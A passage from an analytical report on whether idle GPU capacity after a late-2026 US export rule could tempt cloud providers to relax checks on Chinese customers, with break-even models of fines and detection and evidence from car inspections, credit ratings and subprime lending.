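- $300 million for a data center in Thailand. A private credit fund withdrew.

Bridge accounts for 85 percent of the total, and its main business is housing other companies' servers. Aolani is the only one of the four that the summary describes as a neocloud. Among the loans that have become public, the freeze therefore affected lending for data-center buildings more than lending to GPU clouds. The frozen loans were also a limited part of the lending boom. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026), a Bloomberg story, puts loans to data-center companies in the Asia-Pacific region at more than $49 billion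 since 2023.

Some lenders had pulled back before the rule took effect. The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026) reported on 17 November that several bankers reviewing deals with Chinese customers had already decided to stay out or wait. By early December, lenders increasingly wanted to see a US export licence before releasing money for chips (The News International, *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres*, 2026). Banks were also delaying plans to share loans with other lenders because some borrowers might not get licences (AsiaOne, *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, 2026).

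A stalled loan doesn't necessarily leave chips idle, because a company that can't borrow may never buy them. Suppliers had stopped delivering many of the chips anyway. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told local partners about a temporary suspension of shipments. The server makers Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in the region that they could not ship existing orders. The restrictions reduced both the supply of new chips and the demand for those already there, which may be one reason prices fell so little.

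More installed chips could lose their customers at the 17 February deadline if many existing services still have no licence by then.

Chinese companies still want the chips. Stan reports that a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. Such a server normally holds eight chips, which would cost about $504,000 a year to rent at $7.19 an hour each, so the top grey-market price would cover nearly seven years of rental. A Chinese developer that could still rent abroad might save money even if it paid well above the market rate. The Asian providers with the most empty capacity are close to customers who would fill it, but they now need a licence to serve those customers on a large scale.

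### Which chips are likely to be idle

The Asian surplus is **capacity that lost a class of customer**. It affects neoclouds in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan that rented to Chinese companies, even if they had dozens of such customers, none especially large. Their chips are modern, so other developers should want them. Training can run almost anywhere, since nobody is waiting for an instant reply. A chatbot run from Malaysia would respond to American users with some delay, and an American company with sensitive data may not want to send it there. Most of this slack could disappear within months if the shortage elsewhere continues, though this is a guess.

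**Sites whose main customer left.** Some data centers depend on one anchor customer, so losing that contract can empty most of the building. Garcia Herrero calculates that Bridge and DayOne hold 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and she links both to China mainly through ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. If the main customer leaves, an operator that only houses servers may have an empty hall, while a neocloud that bought the chips itself has idle chips and a loan. This can happen anywhere, whether ByteDance leaves a site in Malaysia or an American AI startup renting in Texas fails.

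**Small or poorly connected clusters.** Many GPU clouds are small. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, tracked 209 providers in November 2025, up from 169 that March and 124 in October 2024. They reviewed 84, which they say cover 95 percent of the market by volume, leaving about 5 percent for the other 125. Only 37 of the 84 earned one of SemiAnalysis's four recommended ratings. The reviewers also withheld ratings from providers that were completely sold out, so the other 47 did not necessarily lack customers.

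Still, a weak provider may struggle to rent out its chips even in a shortage. Large training runs need thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and a provider with 200 chips in one building and 300 in another can't offer that. Some providers are also slow at basic tasks. In one of SemiAnalysis's tests, the best providers downloaded a standard 22-gigabyte software package in under ten seconds, while many in the lowest recommended tier took more than four minutes. SemiAnalysis also found that some users would not consider even a middle-tier provider, however low its price. Cutting prices may therefore not bring a weak provider enough customers, and it might turn to marketplaces or resellers instead. There is no public count of how many have done so.

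**Older chips.** H100 prices in late 2026 give little sign of spare capacity. Spare capacity is more likely among A100s, the previous generation. SemiAnalysis counts offering nothing newer than an A100 as a critical failure, which keeps a provider off its recommended list. H100s could also become harder to rent out later, especially if many long contracts end at about the same time. For example, a four-year contract that began in late 2023 ends in late 2027, and the provider will then have to find new customers for chips that are two or more generations old.

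### Contracts and debt

A large neocloud can be fully booked for years while a small one nearby is half empty, because much of the large one's revenue doesn't depend on the current market. According to CoreWeave's prospectus for its March 2025 stock-market listing, committed contracts averaging about four years brought in 96 percent of its 2024 revenue. These contracts are generally take-or-pay, so the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. If the rental price halved, the drop would affect CoreWeave mainly when it signed new contracts or renewed old ones.

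Take-or-pay also changes who has the spare capacity. If a customer has paid for 5,000 chips and needs 3,000, the provider has no unsold chips, but the customer has 2,000 to rent out if its contract allows it. Cheah described this kind of resale in 2024. The provider itself may never check the person who ends up using the chips.

A few customers account for much of this business. Microsoft supplied 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. In September 2025, Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, disclosed a Microsoft contract worth $17.4 billion through 2031 and planned to borrow against it. IREN, a bitcoin miner that moved into AI, announced a five-year, $9.7 billion Microsoft contract that November, with 20 percent paid in advance. Lenders like such contracts because Microsoft is very likely to pay. But if Microsoft decided it needed fewer outside chips, several neoclouds could lose their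 best customer when their contracts came up for renewal, and they would all be looking for replacements at the same time.

SemiAnalysis wrote in November 2025 that its highest-rated providers had booked nearly $400 billion of future revenue since March 2025. Oracle, a far larger and older company than any neocloud, probably accounts for most of it. Even so, the $12.58 billion of business lost or delayed after the November 2026 rule looks small next to that total. It could seriously hurt a handful of Asian providers without making much difference to the industry.

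Debt determines how long a provider can wait for a good customer. CoreWeave owed about $8 billion at the end of 2024 but had $15.1 billion of contracted revenue still to come. A small neocloud may have a loan and hardly any long contracts. Suppose one spends $100 million on 2,000 chips and the equipment that connects them, borrowing $80 million of it at 10 percent interest and repaying the loan in equal instalments over four years. It owes about $2 million a month, or $1.39 per chip per hour.

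At the H100's October price of $2.74, this neocloud has to sell 51 percent of its chip-hours to pay its lenders, before paying for electricity, space or staff. At $2, it has to sell 69 percent. If a customer renting three-quarters of the chips leaves and the rest stay rented at $2.74, they bring in about $1 million a month, half of what the neocloud owes its lenders each month. It would then need a new customer within months, unless it had a lot of cash or lenders willing to wait. A provider that owns its chips outright could survive leaving them idle for the same period, though it would have a bad year.

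A take-or-pay clause would help a provider if the customer had changed its mind. It may help much less when a government restricts the service, since contracts often excuse both sides from doing something that has become illegal. Some Asian neoclouds may therefore have lost income that looked secure when they took out their loans. The number is unclear because their contracts are mostly private.

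Southeast Asian data centers also rely more on banks than American ones do. According to Garcia Herrero, companies built 16 percent of the region's capacity for their own use, compared with 48 percent in the United States, and bank loans pay for most of the rest. American hyperscalers can draw on their own profits, bonds and private credit. They can also use spare chips for their own AI products, so replacing a lost cloud customer is much less urgent for them.

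Neoclouds in Southeast Asia that borrowed to buy modern chips for Chinese companies are therefore probably under the most pressure to find customers. But The Business Times reports that banks are also pressing clients for more details about who uses their chips and for proof that they comply with the US rules. So a neocloud that needs a new customer quickly may have to tell its bank who that customer is.

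## When would it pay a provider to look away?

A provider with idle chips has far more to gain from accepting a doubtful customer than a provider with other buyers waiting. Whether the gain outweighs the risk depends on how much the provider could lose and how likely the authorities are to notice. BIS has raised its fines steeply since 2024, but none of the best-known recent cases involved a GPU cloud, so estimates of both the loss and the chance of being caught are partly guesswork for this industry.

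### The value of a doubtful customer

Suppose a new company with an unclear owner wants to rent chips, and the provider suspects that it is a front for a developer in China. A provider that cared only about money would accept if

extra profit > chance of detection × loss if detected

A provider's extra profit from serving a suspicious customer is the profit from that customer minus what the chips would otherwise earn. In a full data center, another buyer would take the chips, so the extra profit is only the premium the suspicious customer pays over that buyer. In an empty data center, the chips would earn nothing, so the extra profit is the whole price minus the running cost, which is mostly electricity.

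Suppose a customer rents 1,024 chips for a year, or 8.97 million chip-hours, at $2.00 an hour, and each chip costs $0.40 an hour to run. (If the chips are H100s outside the United States, this rental is above the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so a Chinese customer would need a licence.) A provider whose chips would otherwise stand idle gains $1.60 per chip-hour, or about $14.4 million. A full provider that gets a premium of $0.20 per chip-hour gains about $1.8 million. If detection would cost either of them $100 million in fines, lost customers and lost supplies, the idle provider can expect to profit when the chance of detection is below 14 percent, and the full one only when it is below 1.8 percent.

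Most data centers are somewhere in between, so the value of a doubtful customer depends on how long the chips would otherwise sit idle. If a clean customer would arrive after three months and pay the same price, the doubtful one is worth $3.6 million and the break-even chance is 3.6 percent. If it would take six months, both figures double. Avoiding six and a half weeks of idle time is worth as much to the provider as the $0.20 premium for the whole year.

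This provider already suspects its customer. More often a provider simply doesn't know and has to decide whether to ask. Asking has a value only if the answer could change the decision:

value of asking = chance that the customer is restricted × (chance of detection × loss − extra profit) − cost of the check

If the chance of detection is 5 percent, a restricted customer carries an expected loss of $5 million. If one in a hundred such applicants is restricted, checking saves the full provider 1 percent of $3.2 million on average, or $32,000, which should cover a thorough check. The idle provider would take the customer whatever the check found, because the $14.4 million it would gain is more than the $5 million expected loss. The check would only cost it money, and learning that the customer is restricted would leave it worse off because it could no longer claim ignorance. US export law counts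 wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but officials still have to prove that the avoidance was wilful.

Plenty of managers would refuse a customer they believed to be breaking the law, even if serving that customer would be profitable. The inequality describes the pressure on managers but doesn't predict what each of them will do.

### Owners with little to lose

The owners of a limited company can lose only what they have put into it. If a provider with $20 million of equity faces a loss of $100 million, it goes bankrupt, and the other $80 million falls on its lenders, its suppliers and a government that can't collect its fine.

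| Provider | Extra profit | Most the owners can lose | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full, ample equity | $1.8 million | $100 million | 1.8% |
| Idle, ample equity | $14.4 million | $100 million | 14% |
| Full, $20 million of equity | $1.8 million | $20 million | 9% |
| Idle, $20 million of equity | $14.4 million | $20 million | 72% |

The table assumes that the owners have withdrawn the profit before the authorities act. If the profit is still in the company, they lose it too, and the last two figures drop to about 8 and 42 percent. Even so, a thinly funded provider with idle chips would accept risks that a well-funded one would refuse.

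A provider has more reason to look away when it is close to bankruptcy. The neocloud in the earlier loan example was funded with $20 million from its owners and $80 million in loans, and it owes its lenders about $2 million a month. If its main customer leaves and nobody replaces it, the owners will almost certainly lose their $20 million. Renting 1,024 chips to the doubtful customer would bring in $1.5 million a month, which covers three-quarters of the loan payments before electricity. If the provider were caught, the owners would lose money they were about to lose anyway, so accepting the customer pays unless detection is almost certain. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Nobody seems to have documented a GPU cloud doing it, but the logic doesn't depend on anything specific to chips.

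Limited liability protects shareholders' other assets, but it does not keep a manager out of prison. Each criminal violation of the export rules carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. In a small neocloud, the founder is often both the main shareholder and the person who signs the contract, and may fear prosecution more than bankruptcy. An outside investor who only urges the founder to fill the data center faces much less personal risk.

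### What would a fine cost?

The maximum civil fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar amount normally rises with inflation, but the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that agencies must keep using the 2025 level in 2026. The year's rent in the example is $17.9 million, so the second limit applies and the highest fine would be $35.9 million, about a third of the loss assumed earlier. To deter the idle provider with that fine alone, BIS would have to catch two in every five such deals.

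BIS might be able to ask for more. Since the November 2026 rule controls the chips themselves, officials could argue that the value of the transaction is the value of the chips. At $50,000 per chip including network equipment, as in the loan example, twice that value is about $102 million. BIS hasn't tested this argument, since the rule is less than three weeks old.

Companies don't always pay the maximum. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, did when it agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, twice the value of its sales. But the German manufacturer Bosch paid $36 million on $72 million of sales to Huawei and its affiliates, or half their value (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). At Bosch's rate, the fine in the example would be $9 million, and the idle provider would still be more than $5 million ahead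 even if BIS caught it every time.

However, Bosch had reported itself, and the Department of Justice gave this as one reason for not prosecuting. A provider that waited for investigators could expect worse treatment. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) cites one of the recent settlements as a reminder that timely self-disclosure still reduces penalties, even in semiconductor cases. The prospect of lower penalties gives a provider some reason to recheck existing customers after the market recovers. It may also reassure a provider that accepts a doubtful customer now and plans to report itself if problems emerge.

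The reasons these companies got into trouble are as useful as the amounts. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by a law firm, describes three cases that resemble what a GPU cloud might do:

- Cadence Design Systems sold chip-design software to a customer that was an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" this. Some exports to a related company came after Cadence's own lawyers had spotted the connection. Combined penalties and forfeitures were $140 million.
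- Applied Materials moved some assembly and testing to South Korea to avoid losing the business of a customer that the US had put on the Entity List. Its compliance staff then applied the wrong legal test and concluded that the goods no longer counted as American.
- Bosch's export-control team was too small and inexpert to deal with a rule that BIS had added in 2020.

The Applied Materials case most resembles that of a provider short of customers, because the threat of losing a customer led to the violation. The Cadence case is the best precedent against looking away, because BIS relied on warning signs that should have led the company to investigate further. But all three are large companies with a lot to lose, and a fraction of a $140 million penalty would bankrupt many neoclouds.

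Total fines have risen fast. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that they rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that administrative penalties in 2026 had already doubled the previous year's. He said that too many companies used to treat export controls as a cost of doing business. He was asking for a bigger budget, but the individual settlements are public and support the trend he described. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that pending legislation could raise fines further. It also notes that government training and outreach have slowed, which would mostly hurt small providers without an export lawyer.

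Prosecutions so far have been about moving hardware. The U.S. Department of Justice obtained guilty pleas from a Texas man and his company over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In November 2025 it announced charges against four people accused of sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. More recently, federal agents arrested a California company owner over more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Sentences can be far below the maximum. In June 2026, a Chinese national convicted of conspiring to export AI chips got a year and a day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

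These cases should frighten a manager who is thinking of shipping servers to Shenzhen, but they are less relevant to one who rents servers to a Singapore company without asking who owns it. Until 19 November, renting to Chinese companies was generally legal, so there was little to prosecute.

### How likely is BIS to notice?

Nobody can calculate the chance of detection, because BIS knows how many cases it opens but not how many it misses. Its workload suggests the chance isn't high. In July 2026 its enforcement unit had 299 positions, 25 of them overseas, to cover every kind of controlled American export. Kessler told Congress that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked for 669 positions, including 65 overseas. Each agent handled an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*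 (2025).

Field offices are small too. A former senior agent told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that most have about 10 to 12 agents. Coverage is even thinner abroad. Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* describes a single export control officer responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The foundation was arguing for more money, and the number of officers may have risen since, because BIS received $44 million more for fiscal year 2026 and began hiring agents and overseas officers. BIS had already grown before that, from 403 funded positions across the whole bureau in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to the congressional watchdog GAO, which criticised the bureau for having no long-term workforce plan.

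Renting is easier to investigate than smuggling in one respect, because the chips stay in a known building and the provider's invoices show who paid to use them. Once BIS has a reason to look, it can reconstruct what happened even years later. Getting that reason is hard because a data center serving a hidden Chinese developer looks the same from the outside as any other. Tips from competitors, former employees and journalists may matter more than routine inspections, although this is a guess.

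Investigations are also slow. The U.S. Department of Commerce began investigating the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in 2024, and its *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026) still described an open criminal investigation in November 2026. A penalty two years away matters little to a company with a loan payment due next month. Even a healthy company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year would treat a $100 million loss in two years as an $83 million loss today.

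### Losing the supply of chips

A provider that buys Nvidia chips has to keep both BIS and Nvidia satisfied. Either can cut off its supplies, and Nvidia can do so without proving anything in court. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators had asked it for sales records.

BIS's version is much harsher. A denial order bars a company from taking any part in transactions covered by US export rules, and bars others from dealing with it in them. BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days at a time without first hearing the company's side. The provider could perhaps keep its existing chips running, but it would have trouble getting spare parts and software updates, and cautious customers would probably leave. Over 180 days, the neocloud that owes $2 million a month would have to make about $12 million in loan payments.

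A supply cut-off hurts a provider less when customers are scarce. In late 2026, buyers waited months for new chips, so a provider that lost its place in the queue gave up a lot of profit. A provider with a half-empty building has little use for more chips and would lose much less. A glut therefore raises the gain from a doubtful customer and lowers part of the loss. The example keeps the $100 million fixed when it should probably shrink, so the 14 percent underestimates how much risk an idle provider would take.

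Nvidia also checks its partners before it sells to them. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, a spokesperson said that field operations, finance and compliance teams evaluate and clear all cloud partners before they can receive products, even through another manufacturer. Aolani, one of the neoclouds whose loans later stalled, passed these checks. It dates from late 2023, has a Cayman Islands holding company and owned about $100 million of hardware. It had been renting H100s to ByteDance since February 2025, and Nvidia had no objection to its plan for a $2.5 billion cluster, 25 times the value of its existing hardware, for the same customer.

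The plan complied with the rules at the time, so Nvidia didn't fail to enforce any of them. But a young company that depended on a single customer would find it hard to turn that customer away later. If Nvidia's finance team considered this, they didn't treat it as a reason to refuse.

The vetting can also miss what buyers do afterwards. A CBS News investigation, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that some US companies with Chinese owners had leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

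In early November 2026 Nvidia reportedly went further and told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that cited five people familiar with the matter. The demand covers only new contracts. Nvidia's sales staff delivered it verbally, and the company neither confirmed nor denied it. *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that operators with Chinese customers must now track what share of their business those customers make up. This requires operators to identify which customers are Chinese, so the demand amounts to a light KYC duty.

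It also gives them a reason to get the answer wrong. Under the cap, every 51 chips rented to non-Chinese customers leave room for 49 rented to Chinese ones. A provider that books a Chinese-owned Singapore company as Singaporean rents out those chips and can then rent nearly as many to openly Chinese customers. When genuine non-Chinese customers are scarce, this is the cheapest way to meet the target. Whether Nvidia would notice depends on whether it audits the shares, and nothing in the reports suggests that it does.

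Two weeks later the November 2026 rule made the cap less important for large Chinese customers. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia then warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. Nvidia seems to be tightening its demands as Washington tightens its rules, and it has a commercial reason to go no further than it must. It faces the same inequality as its partners. When chips are scarce, it can refuse a dubious neocloud and sell to the next in line, but if it had unsold chips, refusing would cost it the whole sale.

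### Lenders and large customers

Limited liability shifts losses to lenders, which gives them a reason to monitor borrowers. Loan agreements usually require the borrower to obey the law, so a serious export violation lets the bank demand its money back. A bank can also ask for customer lists and licences before it pays out, as Asian banks have been doing, and unlike BIS, it can refuse to lend without them. A careful lender could therefore make detection much more likely than 25 overseas officials can.

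Lenders may be less keen to know who a neocloud's customers are once they have paid out the loan. Suppose the neocloud with the $80 million loan loses its main customer, and its chips would fetch only $50 million in a forced sale. The bank loses $30 million if the neocloud defaults, but may lose nothing if it finds a new tenant and keeps paying. Asking who the tenant is could end the deal that makes those payments possible. Falling chip prices strengthen the incentive not to ask, because they reduce what the bank could recover. Much of the reported scrutiny in Asia was about money that banks had not yet released, when they had little to lose by refusing. It isn't known how banks treat struggling neoclouds that have already borrowed, and the loan terms are mostly private.

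The risk of losing a large, clean customer is probably a stronger restraint. IREN's five-year contract with Microsoft is worth $9.7 billion, or about $1.9 billion in profit if a fifth of that is profit. Risking it for $14.4 million would pay only if the chance of losing the contract was below about 0.7 percent. Even if Microsoft couldn't cancel immediately over another customer's conduct, it could decline to renew. A provider like this would want to check its small customers carefully to keep Microsoft's business, whatever BIS did.

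A neocloud that has just lost its anchor tenant has the most to gain from looking away, because its building is empty, and the least to lose, because it has no big contract left to protect. A provider that loses many small customers one after another reaches the same position more slowly. Hyperscalers have much more to lose, even in a glut, because they would be risking their database, storage and office-software business for a few million dollars of chip rental.

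### When a shortage is more tempting

So far, a glut looks clearly worse for customer checks. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumed $0.20 premium, and a restricted buyer may offer far more when chips are hard to get.

Grey-market prices give a rough limit on the premium a provider could charge for looking away. On 9 November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million, as China was left with fewer ways to get Nvidia chips. The later report of up to $3.4 million for a server in Shenzhen may describe the same eight-chip machine. Spread over four years of continuous use, $2.8 million comes to $10.00 per chip-hour and $3.4 million to $12.10. The market rent for a B300 was $7.19 in late November. A developer whose only alternative was the grey market could therefore pay a premium of roughly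 $2.80 to $4.90 an hour and be no worse off, without counting the electricity it would also have to pay for if it bought the server.

For 1,024 chips over a year, this premium comes to between $25 million and $44 million. A full data center could therefore gain more from a restricted B300 customer than the idle provider in the example gains from one paying the ordinary price. These figures are the most a buyer might rationally pay, and no public record shows anyone paying that much. But because such a premium is possible, a chip shortage doesn't guarantee that providers will be honest.

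If a worldwide glut cut the price of B300s to $3 an hour, grey-market prices would presumably fall too, and so would the premium a restricted buyer would pay for special treatment. An idle provider would then gain $2.60 an hour from a customer paying the market price, slightly less than the lower premium available during the shortage. Chinese buyers would still pay some premium however far prices fell, since the law keeps them from placing large orders even when chips are plentiful. Lower prices would also make it cheaper for them to spread smaller, legal orders over several providers.

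The two temptations lead to different kinds of misconduct. A provider that charges a restricted buyer $3 above the market knows what it is selling, and the price is evidence against it. In a glut, customers pay the normal rate and the provider doesn't ask who they are. Prosecutors would find the second case much harder to prove, and more people would be willing to take part. Not asking also lets in customers who would never pay a premium, such as fraudsters or developers who want to avoid attention for reasons that have nothing to do with China.

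A glut could also eventually leave fewer careless providers by pushing business towards larger and stricter firms. When hyperscalers have spare chips at a good price, customers have less reason to put up with a weak neocloud. Weak neoclouds go bankrupt, and stronger companies buy their chips. The first H100 glut offers little support for this argument, however, since the number of providers that SemiAnalysis tracked grew by about two-thirds between October 2024 and November 2025. Better tracking may explain part of the increase, but it doesn't look like consolidation. Even if weak firms do eventually disappear, they have the most to gain and the least to lose from looking away in the months before they fail.

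A provider gains more from serving a restricted buyer in a shortage than in a glut if the premium the buyer pays in the shortage exceeds the market price in the glut, minus running costs, plus whatever premium the buyer still pays. Other buyers pay hardly any premium in either market, so the main temptation to look away is having idle chips. A provider with equity, legitimate customers and a need for new chips has more to lose and is therefore more cautious, but a glut tends to reduce all three.

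In late 2026, some Asian neoclouds had both idle chips and restricted buyers nearby. Such a provider with 1,024 idle B300s could earn the market rent plus the premium, up to $86 million a year at the lower grey-market price. If being caught meant losing $100 million, accepting would pay unless the chance of detection was above 86 percent. But these neoclouds had unusually attentive banks, an impatient supplier and a February deadline from BIS, so the chance of detection was probably higher for them than for almost any other provider.

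## What happened in other industries that screen their own customers?

Firms in several other industries take money from the people they are supposed to check. When competition gets tougher, they usually become more lenient, though the effects are mostly small and researchers dispute some of them. Most of the studies measure the number of competitors rather than idle capacity, and a provider can have many competitors and still be full, as most GPU clouds were in late 2026. One study follows a firm that had lost its customers, and it is probably the best guide to what would happen in a glut.

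The comparison also depends on which customers want lenient checks. Most customers of a GPU cloud have nothing to hide and want to sign up quickly. A few want a provider that won't check them, and they only have to find one with enough chips, so the laxest provider's checks matter more than the average provider's.

### Car inspections

New York State licenses private garages to run its compulsory emissions tests. A garage has a reason to pass dirty cars, because it wants the owner's repair business, and owners whose cars fail are 11 percent less likely to come back the following year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 and compared garages with many competitors nearby to garages with few.

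Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher, after controlling for the cars' age, mileage and model. Because 93 percent of cars already pass, an increase of that size means that roughly one in eighty of the cars that should fail passes instead. The first competitor seems to have about three times the average effect. Over the four years, the estimate implies at least 39,000 extra passes.

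Two comparisons suggest that the garages were cheating to keep customers. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Also, each competitor added 0.25 points to the pass rate for cars built before 2001, but almost nothing for newer cars. The rules for the older cars made it easier to erase a fault code just before the test. Bennett and colleagues don't consider this definitive proof of cause and effect, because garages choose where to open.

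The difference between old and new cars probably applies to GPU clouds too. A provider under pressure would check less thoroughly where the rule is loose, such as on how far to trace a customer's owners, but would still screen names against the sanctions lists.

New garages with no competitors nearby were almost a percentage point stricter than established ones, but they became more lenient with each nearby competitor, at about four times the rate of established garages. By these estimates, a new garage was more lenient than an established one only when it had five or more competitors within 0.2 miles. This may matter for GPU clouds because many neoclouds are young.

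The study also found that competition reduced the share of very strict stations. Among stations with no competitor nearby, 10.9 percent were in the state's strictest tenth, compared with 9.1 percent of those with at least one. Competition raised the share in the most lenient tenth from 9.6 to 10.4 percent, but this difference was not statistically significant, so competition may or may not have produced more very lax stations. If GPU clouds behaved the same way, a restricted buyer would be refused less often but would not necessarily gain a willing provider that it couldn't have found before.

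New York also fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete by charging less. GPU clouds can lower their prices, and in a glut most would presumably do that before they cut back on customer checks. But once the price is close to the running cost, a provider can compete on little except convenience, and its position becomes more like that of the garages.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until the late 1990s, when a third agency, Fitch, began to expand. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these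 differences to see how Moody's and S&P reacted.

Credit ratings went up as the rating agency Fitch gained market share. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step better. When the comparison followed the same firms over time, the effect shrank to about one firm in nine and was only weakly significant.

The ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch was weak, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch was strong. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, so the agencies had less reason to protect their reputations.

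Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Evidence from other markets gives some support to the original finding. HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023) describes a study in which the global agencies gave stricter ratings where they had more market power. In Japan, S&P's ratings of local firms rose after US regulators recognised a Japanese competitor.

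Who the new competitor is may matter too. In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after the smaller agency DBRS did. DBRS appears to have used fairly lenient ratings to win business. Pressure from regulators made agencies less likely to inflate ratings for market share.

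Nearly every borrower wants a better credit rating, so leniency helps a rating agency with almost all its customers. At a GPU cloud, leniency attracts only the few customers who would fail a check and some who dislike paperwork. But a rating agency also has more reason to be careful, because investors rely on its ratings and can stop trusting it if it inflates them. A GPU cloud doesn't sell its assessments of its customers, so a reputation for careful checks helps it little, except with a supplier, bank or large customer that cares.

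The rating agencies had more competitors, but the ratings business was booming, so they weren't short of work. Moody's revenue grew by 17 percent a year between 1997 and 2007.

### An agency that lost its customers

In July 2011, S&P discovered that it had been using inconsistent methods to rate "fusion" bonds, which bundle large and small mortgages on commercial buildings. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close, and the deal stalled. For more than a year, angry issuers stopped hiring S&P to rate fusion bonds, although they still used it for other types.

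*Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) compares S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave to the same securities. In the three and a half years before the mistake, S&P had never disagreed with the other two on a fusion bond. In September 2012, S&P published new criteria, which some investors criticised as lenient, and within weeks it had a deal to rate. From then on, its ratings were on average about a tenth of a step higher than the others'. Among the riskier securities, where the agencies had more room to disagree, the gap was between a fifth and a quarter of a step.

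S&P was significantly more generous only with larger issuers and larger deals. It did not become more generous with other commercial mortgage bonds, where it still had plenty of business. Its market share recovered by about 28 percentage points relative to the other agencies, roughly half of what it had lost. Higher ratings may not have been the only reason for the recovery, since S&P could also have changed its fees.

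S&P's position when rating fusion bonds resembles that of a GPU cloud with idle chips more closely than anything else in this literature. S&P still had the analysts, models and data to rate these bonds, so each new deal would have cost it little. It lowered its standards only where it was short of customers, and mostly for the customers who could bring in the most money. A neocloud would have a similar reason to relax its checks for a 1,000-chip order but not for an eight-chip one.

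But the shift was small, and the study includes only 32 fusion deals that S&P rated, some of them from before the mistake. S&P was also a large, profitable company that didn't need this business to survive. A neocloud with one empty building and a loan would be under much more pressure. That pressure may be weaker in one way, though, because dropping checks can't fill a data center unless enough of the available customers would fail them. There were probably enough such customers near Singapore in late 2026, but there may not have been in Texas.

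S&P had to publish its new criteria, so investors could see what it was doing, whereas a GPU cloud can relax its checks without telling anyone. JP Morgan hired three other agencies for S&P's first deal, which some investors took as an attempt to reassure them. Even though the change was public, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, took until January 2015 to bar S&P from rating fusion bonds for a year. S&P also paid about $58 million to settle the SEC's charges, which included making false statements about its methods.

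### Lending in a boom

American mortgage lenders had more applicants than ever in the early 2000s, yet many lenders became less careful, which suggests that a shortage of customers isn't the main reason firms stop checking. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) used records of more than 50 million loan applications to compare 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. It focused on subprime lenders, who serve people with weak credit histories and who turned down about half of all applications.

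Subprime lenders rejected fewer applicants where the number of applications grew faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in applications cut the rejection rate by 4 percentage points, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of lenders cut it by 3. When new lenders entered an area, existing lenders became more lenient. Missed payments later rose more sharply in areas with faster growth, so the lenders hadn't simply found better borrowers. In areas where applications were falling, the relationship between applications and rejections was not significant.

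In the journal version, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues (2012) add that lenders in fast-growing areas gave less weight to a loan's size relative to the borrower's income.

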